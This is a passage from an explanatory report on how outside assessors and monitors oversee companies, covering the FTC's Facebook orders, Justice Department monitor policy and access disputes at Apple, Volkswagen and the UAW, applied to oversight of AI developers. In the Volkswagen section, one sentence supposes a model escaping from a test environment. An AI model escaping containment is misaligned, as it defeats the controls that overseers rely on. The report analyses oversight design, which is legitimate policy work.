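| Facebook checked too little on developers and did not have to report misuse | Facebook must test developers' compliance every year. It must tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days about confirmed misuse affecting 500 or more users | The 30 days start only when Facebook has confirmed the misuse |
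| Directors and top managers could stay out of it | A committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter, and the chief executive certifies compliance | The chief executive does not have to read the assessor's report |

Facebook still selects the assessor. The 2012 order already required the FTC to approve the choice, and the new settlement added approval by the Justice Department and the directors' privacy committee. Managers cannot dismiss an assessor unless a majority of that committee agrees. When it announced the settlement, the FTC (2019) said that it could also remove the assessor. But the order gives the agency only a right to approve the choice for each assessment, so to remove an assessor it would probably have to refuse approval for the next assessment.

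The committee must spend part of every quarterly meeting with the assessor, without management. After each two-year review, they must also privately discuss any "problems or difficulties with management". An assessor who is being obstructed therefore has a regular chance to tell people who can act on it. Facebook also had to amend its corporate charter so that removing a committee member for doing this job in good faith requires two-thirds of shareholders' votes. Zuckerberg controlled more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he alone could not remove a member for that reason.

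His own certification is weaker than it sounds. Every quarter he must sign a statement that the privacy program complies with the order in all material respects and that the company has corrected or disclosed every serious breach he knows of. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. But under the order he may rely only on his personal knowledge, statements from his staff, and internal summaries of privacy reviews and incidents, a list that omits the assessor's findings. He could properly certify compliance without reading the assessor's report, as long as he did not already know about a problem in it.

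The access clause is more impressive. It covers all relevant material Facebook has, except what is legally privileged. Under the same clause, an AI developer could not withhold training logs from its assessor as trade secrets. The FTC can demand the assessor's documents within ten days, and the assessor cannot withhold them as confidential, proprietary or even privileged. Facebook must also answer the FTC's written requests within 14 days and let the agency interview willing staff.

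The order lasts 20 years, until April 2040. If the government files a complaint in federal court alleging a violation, the 20 years start again from that date, unless the complaint fails.

### Objections to the settlement

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, on party lines. Rohit Chopra, one of the two dissenting Democrats, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect and how to use it, as long as it documented its decisions. According to The Hill, privacy groups and members of both parties in Congress similarly complained that the settlement created a "paper trail" and left Facebook's business model alone. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

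Both dissenters also objected to the release from liability that Facebook got in return. The settlement ended any claim that the company, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, along with every other consumer-protection claim against them that the FTC knew about by then.

The Republican majority replied that the FTC could not have won as much at trial. A lawsuit would have taken years, and even if the agency won, a judge might not have ordered Facebook to reorganise its board and privacy program. This is a fair defence of the governance clauses, which a company does seem more likely to negotiate than a judge to impose. It is less convincing as a defence of releasing claims in exchange for untested relief.

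Judge Timothy Kelly also had doubts when he approved the court's part of the deal in April 2020. EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) quotes him calling Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and "unscrupulous", and saying he "might well have fashioned different remedies" if the choice had been his. PYMNTS reported that he considered critics' concerns about the adequacy of privacy law "largely for Congress". Kelly warned that if the government accused Facebook of further violations, he "may not apply quite the same deference" to another deal.

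The paper-trail objection is serious for privacy, because a company can document a harmful practice perfectly. It matters less for agreed oversight of AI, where the immediate aim is to let an outsider see the records. The test for that aim is whether the assessor's work improved.

### Protiviti's first assessment

Facebook replaced PwC with the consulting firm Protiviti. FTC staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. The first assessment covered the six months from 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021. Facebook sent the report, more than 230 pages long, to the FTC on 1 July.

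According to *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021), Protiviti said it had worked independently of management's assertions, and it based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It reviewed documents, interviewed people and tested whether outside apps could do only what Facebook's rules allowed. Facebook (2021) said in its covering letter that Protiviti's report had credited the company with giving "extensive access" to its leaders, employees and information. Protiviti met the board's privacy committee four times in the six months. Facebook made changes in response to several of Protiviti's comments immediately, without waiting for the final report.

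The conclusions were mixed. Protiviti thought the program "logical and appropriately comprehensive", and found that the main elements of an effective program were in place, although some were much less mature than others. Facebook had rebuilt the program from scratch instead of patching the old one. But the "gaps and weaknesses" showed that "substantial additional work" and more investment were necessary. Facebook's letter responds to three broad observations:

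- The internal privacy department needed to become a properly independent check on the product teams.
- Staff across the company needed to take documentation and controls more seriously.
- Facebook needed to rely more on automated tools to protect privacy.

Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, presented the report as an early check on a 20-year project. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), he wrote that the agreement with the FTC had already improved virtually every aspect of how the company protected privacy. Six months is very early to judge such a large program, and an assessor who found no gaps at that stage would have been hard to believe.

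Outsiders could learn very little about the gaps because Facebook and the FTC redacted the report before releasing it to the news service MLex. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, found that they had blacked out even the number of documents Protiviti had read and the number of people it had interviewed. They had also removed the description of how Protiviti tested outside apps, which were the source of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook said that the law protected its confidential commercial information and that the FTC had made the final decisions on redactions. However, the number of interviews Protiviti held seems unlikely to help a competitor.

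The FTC had the full report, so the redactions did not weaken its own oversight. But they prevented researchers and journalists from checking the assessor's work, as Gray had done with PwC's reports.

### The FTC's 2023 proposal

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again. By then Lina Khan chaired the commission, and Slaughter, who had dissented from the 2019 settlement, was still a member. The agency gave three main reasons.

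The first was the privacy program, where the FTC relied heavily on Protiviti's findings and its staff's own investigation. The FTC listed weaknesses in almost every area, including risk assessment, new product reviews, incident handling, data deletion and staff training. It considered the problems with outside developers especially significant because they concerned the same areas as its previous case. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* contains the details in more than a thousand numbered paragraphs, most of which are omitted from the public version.

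In April 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook announced that an app would lose access to a user's data if that person had not used it for 90 days. Because of a coding mistake, some expired apps kept receiving private information until June 2020. PwC's final assessment had covered the feature's first ten months, but a Facebook engineer found the mistake while reading code on 16 June 2020. The company told the FTC on 29 June.

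The third reason involved Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13. Facebook had told parents that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. At various times between June 2018 and July 2019, coding errors let some children join group chats or video calls with unapproved contacts.

Under the proposed changes, Meta could use information about people under 18 only to provide its services and keep those services secure. It could never make money from the information, even after those people became adults, and this ban would cover using it to improve Meta's own models and algorithms. Meta would also have to protect the information held by companies it bought, a subject on which FTC staff had found PwC's 2015 report lacking.

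Most importantly for the assessor, Meta could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order and had "no material gaps or weaknesses". A law firm's commentary, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), complained that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The complaint is reasonable because the condition applied to the whole privacy program, so a weakness in how Meta trained its staff could have delayed an unrelated button on Instagram. The many gaps that Protiviti found in its first report would probably have stopped every launch.

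Such a power could also make the assessor less candid. An assessor who only writes reports can describe a weakness without doing the client much harm. If every serious weakness halted the client's new products, the client would press the assessor much harder to call it minor. For an AI developer, a narrower condition would make more sense, such as having an assessor confirm that the developer has completed specified tests of a particular model before releasing it.

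Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) rejected the accusations. The company said it had complied with all the order's requirements after the first assessment, had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure, and had worked intensively on Protiviti's findings. Meta and the FTC were relying on the same report, with Meta citing the words "appropriately comprehensive" and the FTC citing the gaps. The order requires the assessor to find gaps but does not specify how numerous or serious they must be to amount to a violation.

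### Meta's court challenges

The FTC used its power to reopen its own orders instead of suing in federal court for another penalty, as it had in 2019. This meant that the commission itself would propose the changes, hear Meta's objections and decide. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners, supported starting the process but doubted whether the ban on making money from minors' data was connected closely enough to the original order and the alleged violations. Under a similar rule from Firefighters v. Cleveland, a decree must stay within the general scope of the complaint.

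To stop the process, Meta first asked Judge Kelly to rule that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement he had approved. In November 2023 he held that he had no power to make that ruling, because he had kept jurisdiction over the court's order, while the detailed privacy rules were in the FTC's separate order. If a company's settlement is split between a court order and an agency order, the judge might therefore protect only the court order.

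Meta then sued the FTC, arguing among other things that the Constitution does not allow the agency to act as both prosecutor and judge in such a case. In March, in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. F.T.C* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the agency's proceeding while the suit continued.

Meta answered the FTC's proposal on 1 April 2024, nearly eleven months after the commission made it. The original deadline was 30 days, but the FTC's case page lists a motion for more time (FTC, 2025). The answer and its companion filing run to more than a thousand pages. In the companion filing, Meta (2024) argues that it addressed all of Protiviti's 2021 findings and that the next assessment, in 2023, affirmed the program's original design. Most of the supporting detail is missing from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

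The commission does not appear to have made a final decision by December 2026, which would leave the 2020 order in force as written. The proposal looks unlikely to be adopted. Khan left the agency in early 2025, and President Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya that March. A ban on using teenagers' data to improve Meta's models would also be hard to reconcile with the White House's instruction to revisit orders that burden AI innovation.

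### Critical reports without a deadline for repairs

The second order produced a better assessment than the first. PwC reported serious problems only after a scandal had exposed them, whereas Protiviti reported them about eight months after its first review period began, without a new scandal to prompt it. The FTC could then use the findings as evidence. The new clauses probably explain much of the improvement, but the earlier $5 billion penalty may also have contributed, since no assessor would have wanted to sign another favorable report that turned out to be wrong.

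The order is much weaker on what happens after a critical report. Facebook's managers must discuss their repair plans with the board's privacy committee, but the FTC does not have to approve them, and the order sets no general deadline for completing the repairs. In 2018, Gray had pointed to a better model, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2016 order against the payments company Dwolla. Dwolla had to write a plan for fixing whatever an outside audit found and send it to the bureau for approval along with the audit report.

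Without such a step, an FTC dissatisfied with the repairs has to sue or reopen the order. The FTC took nearly two years after Protiviti's first report to propose changes, and another three and a half years have passed since. AI developers release new models every few months. If an order copied the Facebook clauses exactly, an assessor might well discover within a year that a developer was not keeping proper training logs, but the developer could release several more models before anyone decided whether that was a violation.

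## How monitors are appointed in Justice Department cases

Facebook hired its own assessors, subject to the government's approval. When the Justice Department settles a criminal case, it has more control over who is appointed. The company proposes several candidates for monitor, prosecutors recommend one, and the office of the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official, makes the final decision. The department can also decide that the company needs no monitor, as it has in nearly all recent cases.

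The Criminal Division, whose Fraud Section handles many of the largest corporate cases, has the best-documented procedure. Galeotti (2025) set out the current rules in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* while he was head of the division.

### Deciding whether a company needs a monitor

Prosecutors may not impose a monitor as a punishment. They must weigh the likely benefits against the cost and disruption to the company, and Galeotti gave them four questions to consider:

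- Might the company commit similar crimes again, and would that seriously harm US interests?
- Could an existing regulator supervise the company well enough?
- How good are the company's compliance program and culture now?
- Has the company tested its controls, and can it keep testing and updating them?

Suppose an AI developer wins a federal contract by claiming that an independent auditor has approved its safety controls, when the developer blocked the audit. Fraud in government procurement is one of Galeotti's examples of a crime serious enough to justify a monitor. The case for appointing a monitor is stronger because AI developers don't have a primary regulator, as banks do.

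But Galeotti also told prosecutors to consider whether a company has made a monitor unnecessary by voluntarily hiring outside auditors or other experts. Each signatory to the September 2026 accord promised to hire an auditor, who could therefore become the company's best argument against a monitor, even though the company controls what the auditor examines. Prosecutors could reject that argument, and probably would if the crime was lying about an audit.

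On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the nine-page memo cites the accord and calls for rigorous internal controls. Since the quality of a company's program affects whether it gets a monitor, a developer that ignored the accord might be more likely to get one in a later criminal case. The department also said that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI, so it would still need a crime to prosecute.

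If the prosecutors on a case want a monitor, they need approval from their supervisors and from the head of the Criminal Division before the search can begin.

### Choosing the monitor

The settlement must describe the monitor's qualifications, responsibilities and term, and explain how to replace a monitor who leaves. The two sides aim to complete the selection within 60 business days of signing, in these steps:

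1. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. It normally has 20 business days to do so.
2. The company certifies that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Each candidate certifies that they have no ties to the company and have not worked for it in the past two years.
3. Prosecutors interview every candidate about their expertise, independence, resources and plans for keeping costs down. They can reject candidates and ask for more. If the company seems unable or unwilling to propose anyone suitable, they can draw up a list themselves.
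4. The prosecutors send their choice to a standing committee of three senior officials and an ethics official, which votes on it.
5. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the committee's recommendation. He can disagree with it but cannot choose or veto a monitor alone.
6. The office of the deputy attorney general approves the candidate or sends the prosecutors back for another.

Requiring all these signatures makes it hard for one official to appoint a friend as monitor. It does less to limit the company's influence, because the candidates ordinarily all come from the company's list.

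The checks also take time. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* reports that senior officials in the Biden administration rejected some of the companies' nominees. The delays meant that monitors would probably still be working after the companies' agreements expired. Sandra Moser, a defence lawyer who once ran the Fraud Section, called this "punitive to the companies".

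A suitable monitor for an AI developer would be hard to find. The monitor would need to understand compliance programs and be able to tell whether a set of training logs is complete, and many people who can assess the logs have worked for the large developers. A lawyer could lead the monitorship with engineers on the team. *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a guide to monitorships by the law firm Winston Taylor, recommends the same solution for candidates who lack legal or accounting experience.

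### From the work plan to the final certification

The monitor starts by writing a work plan that sets out what the team will examine, which documents it needs, whom it will interview and when it will report. The company and the prosecutors can comment on the plan. According to Winston Taylor, companies rarely object to general questions about how they are organised, but often resist questions about the original crime or about current whistleblowers. A detailed plan can reassure a company that the monitor is not reopening the investigation.

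Under Galeotti's rules, the monitor must submit a budget for the entire monitorship with the first work plan. The settlement caps the team's hourly rates. Before each phase of the review, the monitor sends the company and the Criminal Division an updated estimate, and cannot start that phase until the division approves the estimate. The monitor can be paid more than the approved amount only if the division agrees in writing that the extra work is necessary.

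These limits address a real complaint that monitors run up huge bills, but they could also narrow a monitor's inquiry. A monitor who found an unexplained gap in a developer's training logs might need more money to investigate it, and would have to justify the expense to prosecutors before knowing what was missing.

In the first review, the team tests how the company's controls work in practice. Winston Taylor advises monitors to run some tests without warning. The monitor then drafts a report with recommendations and usually lets the company correct factual errors before sending it to the government. The monitor should tell the government sooner about some discoveries, such as a danger to public health, a crime or misconduct by senior managers.

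Foreign-bribery settlements have commonly given companies about five months to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and about two months to object to any they consider too burdensome, expensive or impractical. A company that objects must propose another way of achieving the same goal. If the monitor rejects the alternative, the dispute goes to the prosecutors, and the company usually does not have to carry out the recommendation in the meantime. The prosecutors can later consider the company's refusal when deciding whether it has kept the agreement.

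The monitor then conducts one or more follow-up reviews to check whether the changes work. Galeotti also requires the monitor, the company and the prosecutors to meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent "monitor overreach". In the final report, the monitor typically certifies whether the compliance program is reasonably designed and carried out to prevent and detect the kind of crime that led to the case. The company's leaders must make a similar certification, under penalty of law, whether or not the company had a monitor.

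Unlike the gaps that Facebook's assessor reports, a monitor's recommendations normally have a deadline, and the monitor returns to check what the company did.

### Contracts with prosecutors and orders from judges

Monitors who follow the same procedure can have very different legal powers. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the monitor's right of access comes from the company's contract with prosecutors. If the company withholds a document, the monitor can complain to the prosecutors, who can press the company, seek to extend the agreement, or declare a breach and prosecute. The company cannot be held in contempt for refusing access, because no judge has ordered it to admit the monitor.

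The leading case on judges' limited power over deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) is United States v. Fokker Services, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2016. Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, had told the US government it had illegally sold aircraft parts and services to customers in Iran, Sudan and Myanmar. Prosecutors offered it an 18-month DPA with $21 million in total penalties. A judge had to approve the deal because federal law gives criminal defendants a right to a speedy trial, and a DPA puts the trial on hold.

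Judge Richard Leon refused to approve the deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) because he considered it far too lenient. He wrote that he would have expected a larger fine, a longer period of supervision and a monitor whom the court trusted. The appeals court overturned his decision. It held that a judge can check whether a DPA really gives the company a chance to prove its good conduct, rather than merely evading the time limit for a trial. But a judge cannot reject a DPA because its terms seem too weak, since prosecutors decide whom to charge and with what. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in 2017, in a case about a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

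After Fokker, a judge could not require an AI developer's DPA to include a monitor or to cover training logs in its access clause, even if the judge thought it should.

A guilty plea gives the judge a much larger role. For a felony, the judge can put a company on probation for up to five years and require it to cooperate with a monitor as a condition. The federal sentencing guidelines also suggest letting a probation officer, or experts hired by the court, examine the company's books and records without notice and question its employees. A company that refuses to comply with any condition the judge imposes violates its probation.

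Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, was on probation for crimes connected with a fatal gas explosion when its power lines started several catastrophic wildfires. In 2019 Judge William Alsup added conditions on wildfire safety and told the monitor to inspect the company's tree clearing near power lines without notice. The monitor could look at a new danger without prosecutors first having to negotiate a new agreement with the company. An AI developer's monitor could need the same flexibility if the developer started training models in a way nobody had foreseen when the case ended.

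However, a guilty plea does not always result in a court order requiring a monitor. The company may promise to accept a monitor in its plea agreement, and the judge may accept the plea without making that promise part of the sentence. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) applied the division's usual selection rules to plea agreements as long as the court approved them. The safest way to make the monitor's access enforceable by the court is to write it into the conditions of probation. In a civil case, it belongs in the consent decree, where a judge can enforce it through contempt.

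One advantage of a contract is that prosecutors can threaten a criminal trial without asking anyone's permission. But that threat is too severe for most disputes about access. Prosecutors would hardly put a major AI company on trial for delivering logs three weeks late, whereas a judge could fine it.

### Changes in policy from 2008 to 2026

Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, wrote the department's founding memo on monitors in March 2008, after complaints that prosecutors had given lucrative monitorships to well-connected former officials. He told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against the cost and required that committees consider candidates. The memo covered only deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, although the Criminal Division also used monitors in guilty pleas.

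In October 2018, Brian Benczkowski, who headed the Criminal Division in the first Trump administration, replaced the division's 2009 rules for selecting monitors, as Weil's *DOJ Signals Policy Shift on Corporate Monitors* (2018) recounts. He kept most of the procedure but put more weight on cost. According to K&L Gates' *The Benczkowski Memorandum*, he thought a company probably didn't need a monitor if it could show that its controls worked.

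Under Lisa Monaco, President Biden's deputy attorney general, the department's speeches about monitorships changed more than its written rules. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, quotes her as rescinding, in October 2021, any earlier guidance that monitorships "are disfavored or are the exception". In September 2022 she told prosecutors to start with no presumption for or against a monitor. Polite then gave the Criminal Division ten factors to consider, and barred companies from hiring their monitors for three years after a monitorship ended, up from two. But he too accepted that a company with tested and effective controls might not need a monitor.

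Galeotti's May 2025 memo cut that period to two years and added the rate caps, budgets and three-way meetings. It told prosecutors to ask what a monitor would add to the certification that a company's leaders must sign anyway. The division also began reviewing its existing monitorships and ended several early.

The department made its latest general change on 10 March 2026, when it adopted a single corporate enforcement policy for criminal cases. The policy covers every division except antitrust (Kelley Drye, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). Prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

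Some companies can avoid a monitor even if their report of misconduct does not count as voluntary. In these "near miss" cases, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, a company that cooperates and fixes its problems gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no monitor and a penalty reduced by 50–75%, unless the circumstances are particularly egregious. The first such agreement came in October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment, agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The company had reported the sales only when it expected press coverage.

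A sensible argument for this policy is that prosecutors cannot appoint a monitor for a crime they never hear about, and a company may be more willing to confess if it knows it will not get a monitor. But under this policy, an AI developer could report a serious crime, cooperate fully and face no outside oversight, even if its safety controls were still poor.

### How many monitors the department appoints

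The Justice Department publishes no complete count of monitor appointments. Its *List of Independent Compliance Monitors for Active and Previous Fraud Section Monitorships* (February 2025 version) shows 37 since 2012, grouped by the policy in force at the time.

| Policy | Fraud Section monitors by year of appointment |
|---|---|
| Morford's memo and the 2009 selection rules | 2 in 2012, 4 in 2013, 2 in 2014, 1 in 2015, 10 in 2016, 5 in 2017 |
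| Benczkowski's memo, from October 2018 | 1 in 2018 (before the memo or after it), 4 in 2019, 1 in 2020, 1 in 2021 |
| Monaco's memos, from October 2021 | 5 in 2022, none in 2023, none in 2024 |
| Galeotti's memo, from May 2025 | 1 in 2025 (before the memo) |

A monitor can be appointed in a later year than the settlement. The only monitor appointed in 2025 was for Austal USA, a shipbuilder that had pleaded guilty in August 2024. Sean Tonolli, a senior official in the Fraud Section that year, writes that none of its 2025 settlements imposed a monitor.

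Policy memos explain only part of this pattern. Foreign-bribery cases accounted for eight of the ten appointments in the peak year, 2016. The section appointed five monitors in 2022, after Monaco encouraged their use, but then appointed none for two years while her policy was still in force. With so few appointments, a few large cases in one year can look like a change in policy.

The list also leaves out cases led by prosecutors elsewhere in the department. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 and TD Bank in 2024, and both had to accept monitors. Coverage of earlier years is patchy too, although Mondaq's *Diversity in Monitorship Selection* gives a total of 48 monitors in foreign-bribery cases between 2004 and mid-2018.

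Most companies with reporting duties now report on themselves instead of having a monitor. The Department of Justice's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* counts 39 such companies that year, of which 33 wrote their own reports and six had monitors. The section had 13 active monitorships in April 2020, according to Willkie's *DOJ publishes list of active monitors* (2020).

Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) covers the whole department but counts monitorships and self-reporting requirements together. The share of deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and public decisions not to prosecute that included either one fell from 73% in 2020 to 25% in 2022, and was 39% in 2025. The decline therefore began well before the second Trump administration.

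The Fraud Section published its 2025 figures in January 2026, so a full count for 2026 is unlikely before next year. In May, Winston Taylor expected the number of new monitorships to stay very low under the current administration. An AI developer that settled a federal criminal case today would more likely have to report on itself than open its records to an outside monitor.

### Civil antitrust cases

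The department's Antitrust Division has continued to use monitors in civil cases. Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* predicted that the 2025 policy would have little effect on these monitorships. Guidepost sells monitoring services, so it has a commercial interest in being right, but the law supports its prediction.

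Galeotti's memo binds only the Criminal Division, and the March 2026 policy covers only criminal cases. The Antitrust Division has separate rules even for its criminal cases. In *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*, Assefi (2025) tells companies to propose three candidates unless a judge orders a different process. The deputy attorney general's office must still approve the division's choice, which may be only a recommendation to the court or its probation office.

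Civil antitrust cases usually end in a consent decree. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the department must publish the proposed decree and normally allow 60 days for public comments. A judge must then find that the decree is in the public interest before entering it. The decree can provide for a monitor and set out the monitor's powers.

Civil antitrust monitors also serve a different purpose from criminal ones. A criminal monitor tries to prevent another crime by improving the company's compliance program, so prosecutors can reasonably decide that a company with a good program no longer needs a monitor. An antitrust monitor checks whether the company is carrying out a specific remedy, such as selling a factory to a competitor or giving rivals access to its software. Even an excellent compliance program would not show the court whether the factory had been sold. An order requiring an AI developer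 to keep complete training logs and show them to an outsider would need the same kind of checking.

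## Disputes over what monitors may see

Apple's monitor, the best known in a civil antitrust case, spent his first months arguing with the company about whether he could start work. Monitors at Volkswagen and the United Auto Workers (UAW) also had long disputes over access. This section includes the UAW, a union rather than a company, because its consent decree gives the monitor unusually strong powers and a judge has ruled in detail on what he may see.

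| | Apple | Volkswagen | United Auto Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department | Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general | Neil Barofsky, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block |
| Legal basis | An injunction, after Apple lost an antitrust trial | A guilty plea and a related civil settlement | A consent decree |
| Term | Two years from October 2013 | Three years from 2017 | Six years from 2021 |
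| Main task | Assess Apple's antitrust policies and training | Assess programs to prevent fraud and environmental violations | Remove corruption and unethical practices from the union |

### Apple's e-books monitor

In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five large publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. The government asked for a monitor who would spend ten years checking Apple's compliance with the whole judgment (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2014). Cote's injunction gave the monitor the much narrower task of assessing whether Apple's antitrust policies, "as they exist 90 days after his or her appointment", were reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. Apple had to "take no action to interfere with or to impede" the monitor's work, and its staff could have a lawyer present at interviews.

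Cote appointed Bromwich on 16 October 2013, and within six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), Apple interpreted the 90 days as a waiting period because it was still writing the policies he was supposed to assess, and Bromwich replied that Cote had told him "to get off to a fast start". Both interpretations are plausible, since the clause gave the date of the policies he would judge but not when he could start asking questions.

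On 31 October Apple's lawyer sent the government a formal objection to the timing and scope of the interviews (Boutrous, 2013). The next day Bromwich wrote directly to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, because he thought the company was using its outside lawyers as a shield. He later told a director that a monitor has to "crawl into a company" and that Apple must remove barriers to his access.

Fees further strained the relationship between Apple and Bromwich. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, plus $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer with the expertise he lacked. He billed $138,432 for his first two weeks, and Apple suspected that he had started early to earn more. After mediation, his rate fell to $1,000 an hour.

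In December Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship. The government filed its brief with a sworn statement in which Bromwich responded to Apple and criticised it. Apple then asked Cote to remove him for bias. She refused both requests on 16 January 2014, two days after the disputed 90 days had ended. The U.S. Department of Justice told the appeals court that Apple had almost immediately begun to "slow down . . . if not stonewall" Bromwich's work.

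The Second Circuit let the monitorship go ahead on 10 February, but only after the government accepted a narrow interpretation of it. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance program was appropriate and how the company explained it to staff, but he could not investigate whether they were obeying antitrust law. He could request only documents and interviews relevant to the program.

In May 2015 the appeals court rejected Apple's attempt to remove Bromwich but sharply criticized how the monitorship worked. Because the government approved his fees, he had to negotiate his pay with Apple's opponents, and the judges called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They also described filing his statement with one side's brief as "the opposite of best practice". All his earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and he seemed to expect Apple,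 which had gone to trial and lost, to receive him the same way those companies had.

Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the ruling but thought Apple was largely to blame. The injunction required Apple to raise any objection with the government within ten days, after which Apple could take unresolved disputes to Cote. Apple complained to the government in October but took the argument about the 90 days to Cote only when that period had almost expired. Furman wrote that the company "largely sat on its hands" while its relationship with the monitor deteriorated.

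Bromwich eventually saw enough of the compliance program to write four reports. The public version of the last runs to 144 pages (Bromwich, 2015). His term ended in October 2015, less than five months after the appeals court's decision. Apple failed to remove him, but it got a binding limit on what he could examine. A monitor with the same limit at an AI developer could read the company's rule on keeping training logs but could not check whether engineers followed it.

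### Volkswagen's redacted documents

Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and Thompson became its monitor under the plea agreement and its auditor under a related civil settlement. He and the company disagreed over information it had blacked out.

Plea agreements of that period normally gave a monitor access to all of a company's records except legally privileged ones. If the company wanted to withhold something because it believed the material was privileged or disclosure would break the law, it had to work with the monitor to find a solution. The usual wording set no deadline for finding one.

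Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Volkswagen relied on both, and on privacy rights. German data-protection law limits what an employer may do with personal information about its staff, especially when a recipient is outside the European Union. (Companies elsewhere have cited bank secrecy, or blocking statutes that forbid giving certain documents to foreign authorities.)

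AP's *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* reports that the company had redacted documents before giving them to Thompson, its monitor. The missing information included details of how the cheating had developed, according to Gardner Web's *Compliance Monitor Chides VW Secretiveness in Diesel Scandal*. Thompson made the dispute public in August 2018, more than a year into his three-year term, in the first of three annual reports. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. monitor seeks more transparency* quotes a passage stating that he had "disagreed with some of the VW defendants' assertions" of privilege.

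Volkswagen had good reason to be careful with privileged documents. Investors and car owners were suing it in several countries, and a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it from everyone else. German prosecutors had also raided the Munich office of Jones Day, the law firm investigating the scandal for Volkswagen, and in the summer of 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed them to use the files they had seized.

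No judge appears to have ruled on Thompson's objections, and it is unclear how much of the withheld material he eventually saw. In September 2020 he announced that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team*, published by his deputy's law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the monitorship entirely excluded Porsche, a Volkswagen group company that had also sold diesel cars with the illegal software.

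His certification still has some value despite the redactions, because it concerned new compliance programs. Thompson could test a whistleblower hotline without reading a lawyer's memo about events in 2015. But the redactions would have made it harder for him to judge whether the programs addressed the causes of the fraud. An AI developer's monitor would face the same problem if the company withheld its lawyers' inquiry into how a model had escaped from a test environment. The monitor could still check the new containment measures, but might not know exactly why the old ones had failed.

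### Barofsky's investigation of the UAW

The UAW accepted a monitor after prosecutors had won convictions against more than a dozen people, including two former union presidents. Officials had embezzled union money and taken bribes from employers in exchange for weaker contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting in Part Monitor's Motion to Enforce Consent Decree* sets out the clauses that matter for access:

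- Barofsky has the "authority and duty" to remove corruption, dishonesty and unethical practices from the union.
- He has the same right as the union's president and executive board to bring disciplinary charges.
- He can require anyone in the union to produce "any book, paper, document, record or other tangible object" for a disciplinary hearing.
- Nobody may obstruct his work.
- He may not attend meetings, or parts of meetings, that involve privileged legal advice or strategy for bargaining with employers.

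The first dispute ended quickly. AP's *Federal monitor accuses UAW of concealing misconduct probe* describes a 2022 report in which Barofsky said the union had concealed its own investigation into an official's handling of cash. He had alerted the federal prosecutor in Detroit, who told the union it was violating a court order. Barofsky wrote that the union then behaved properly.

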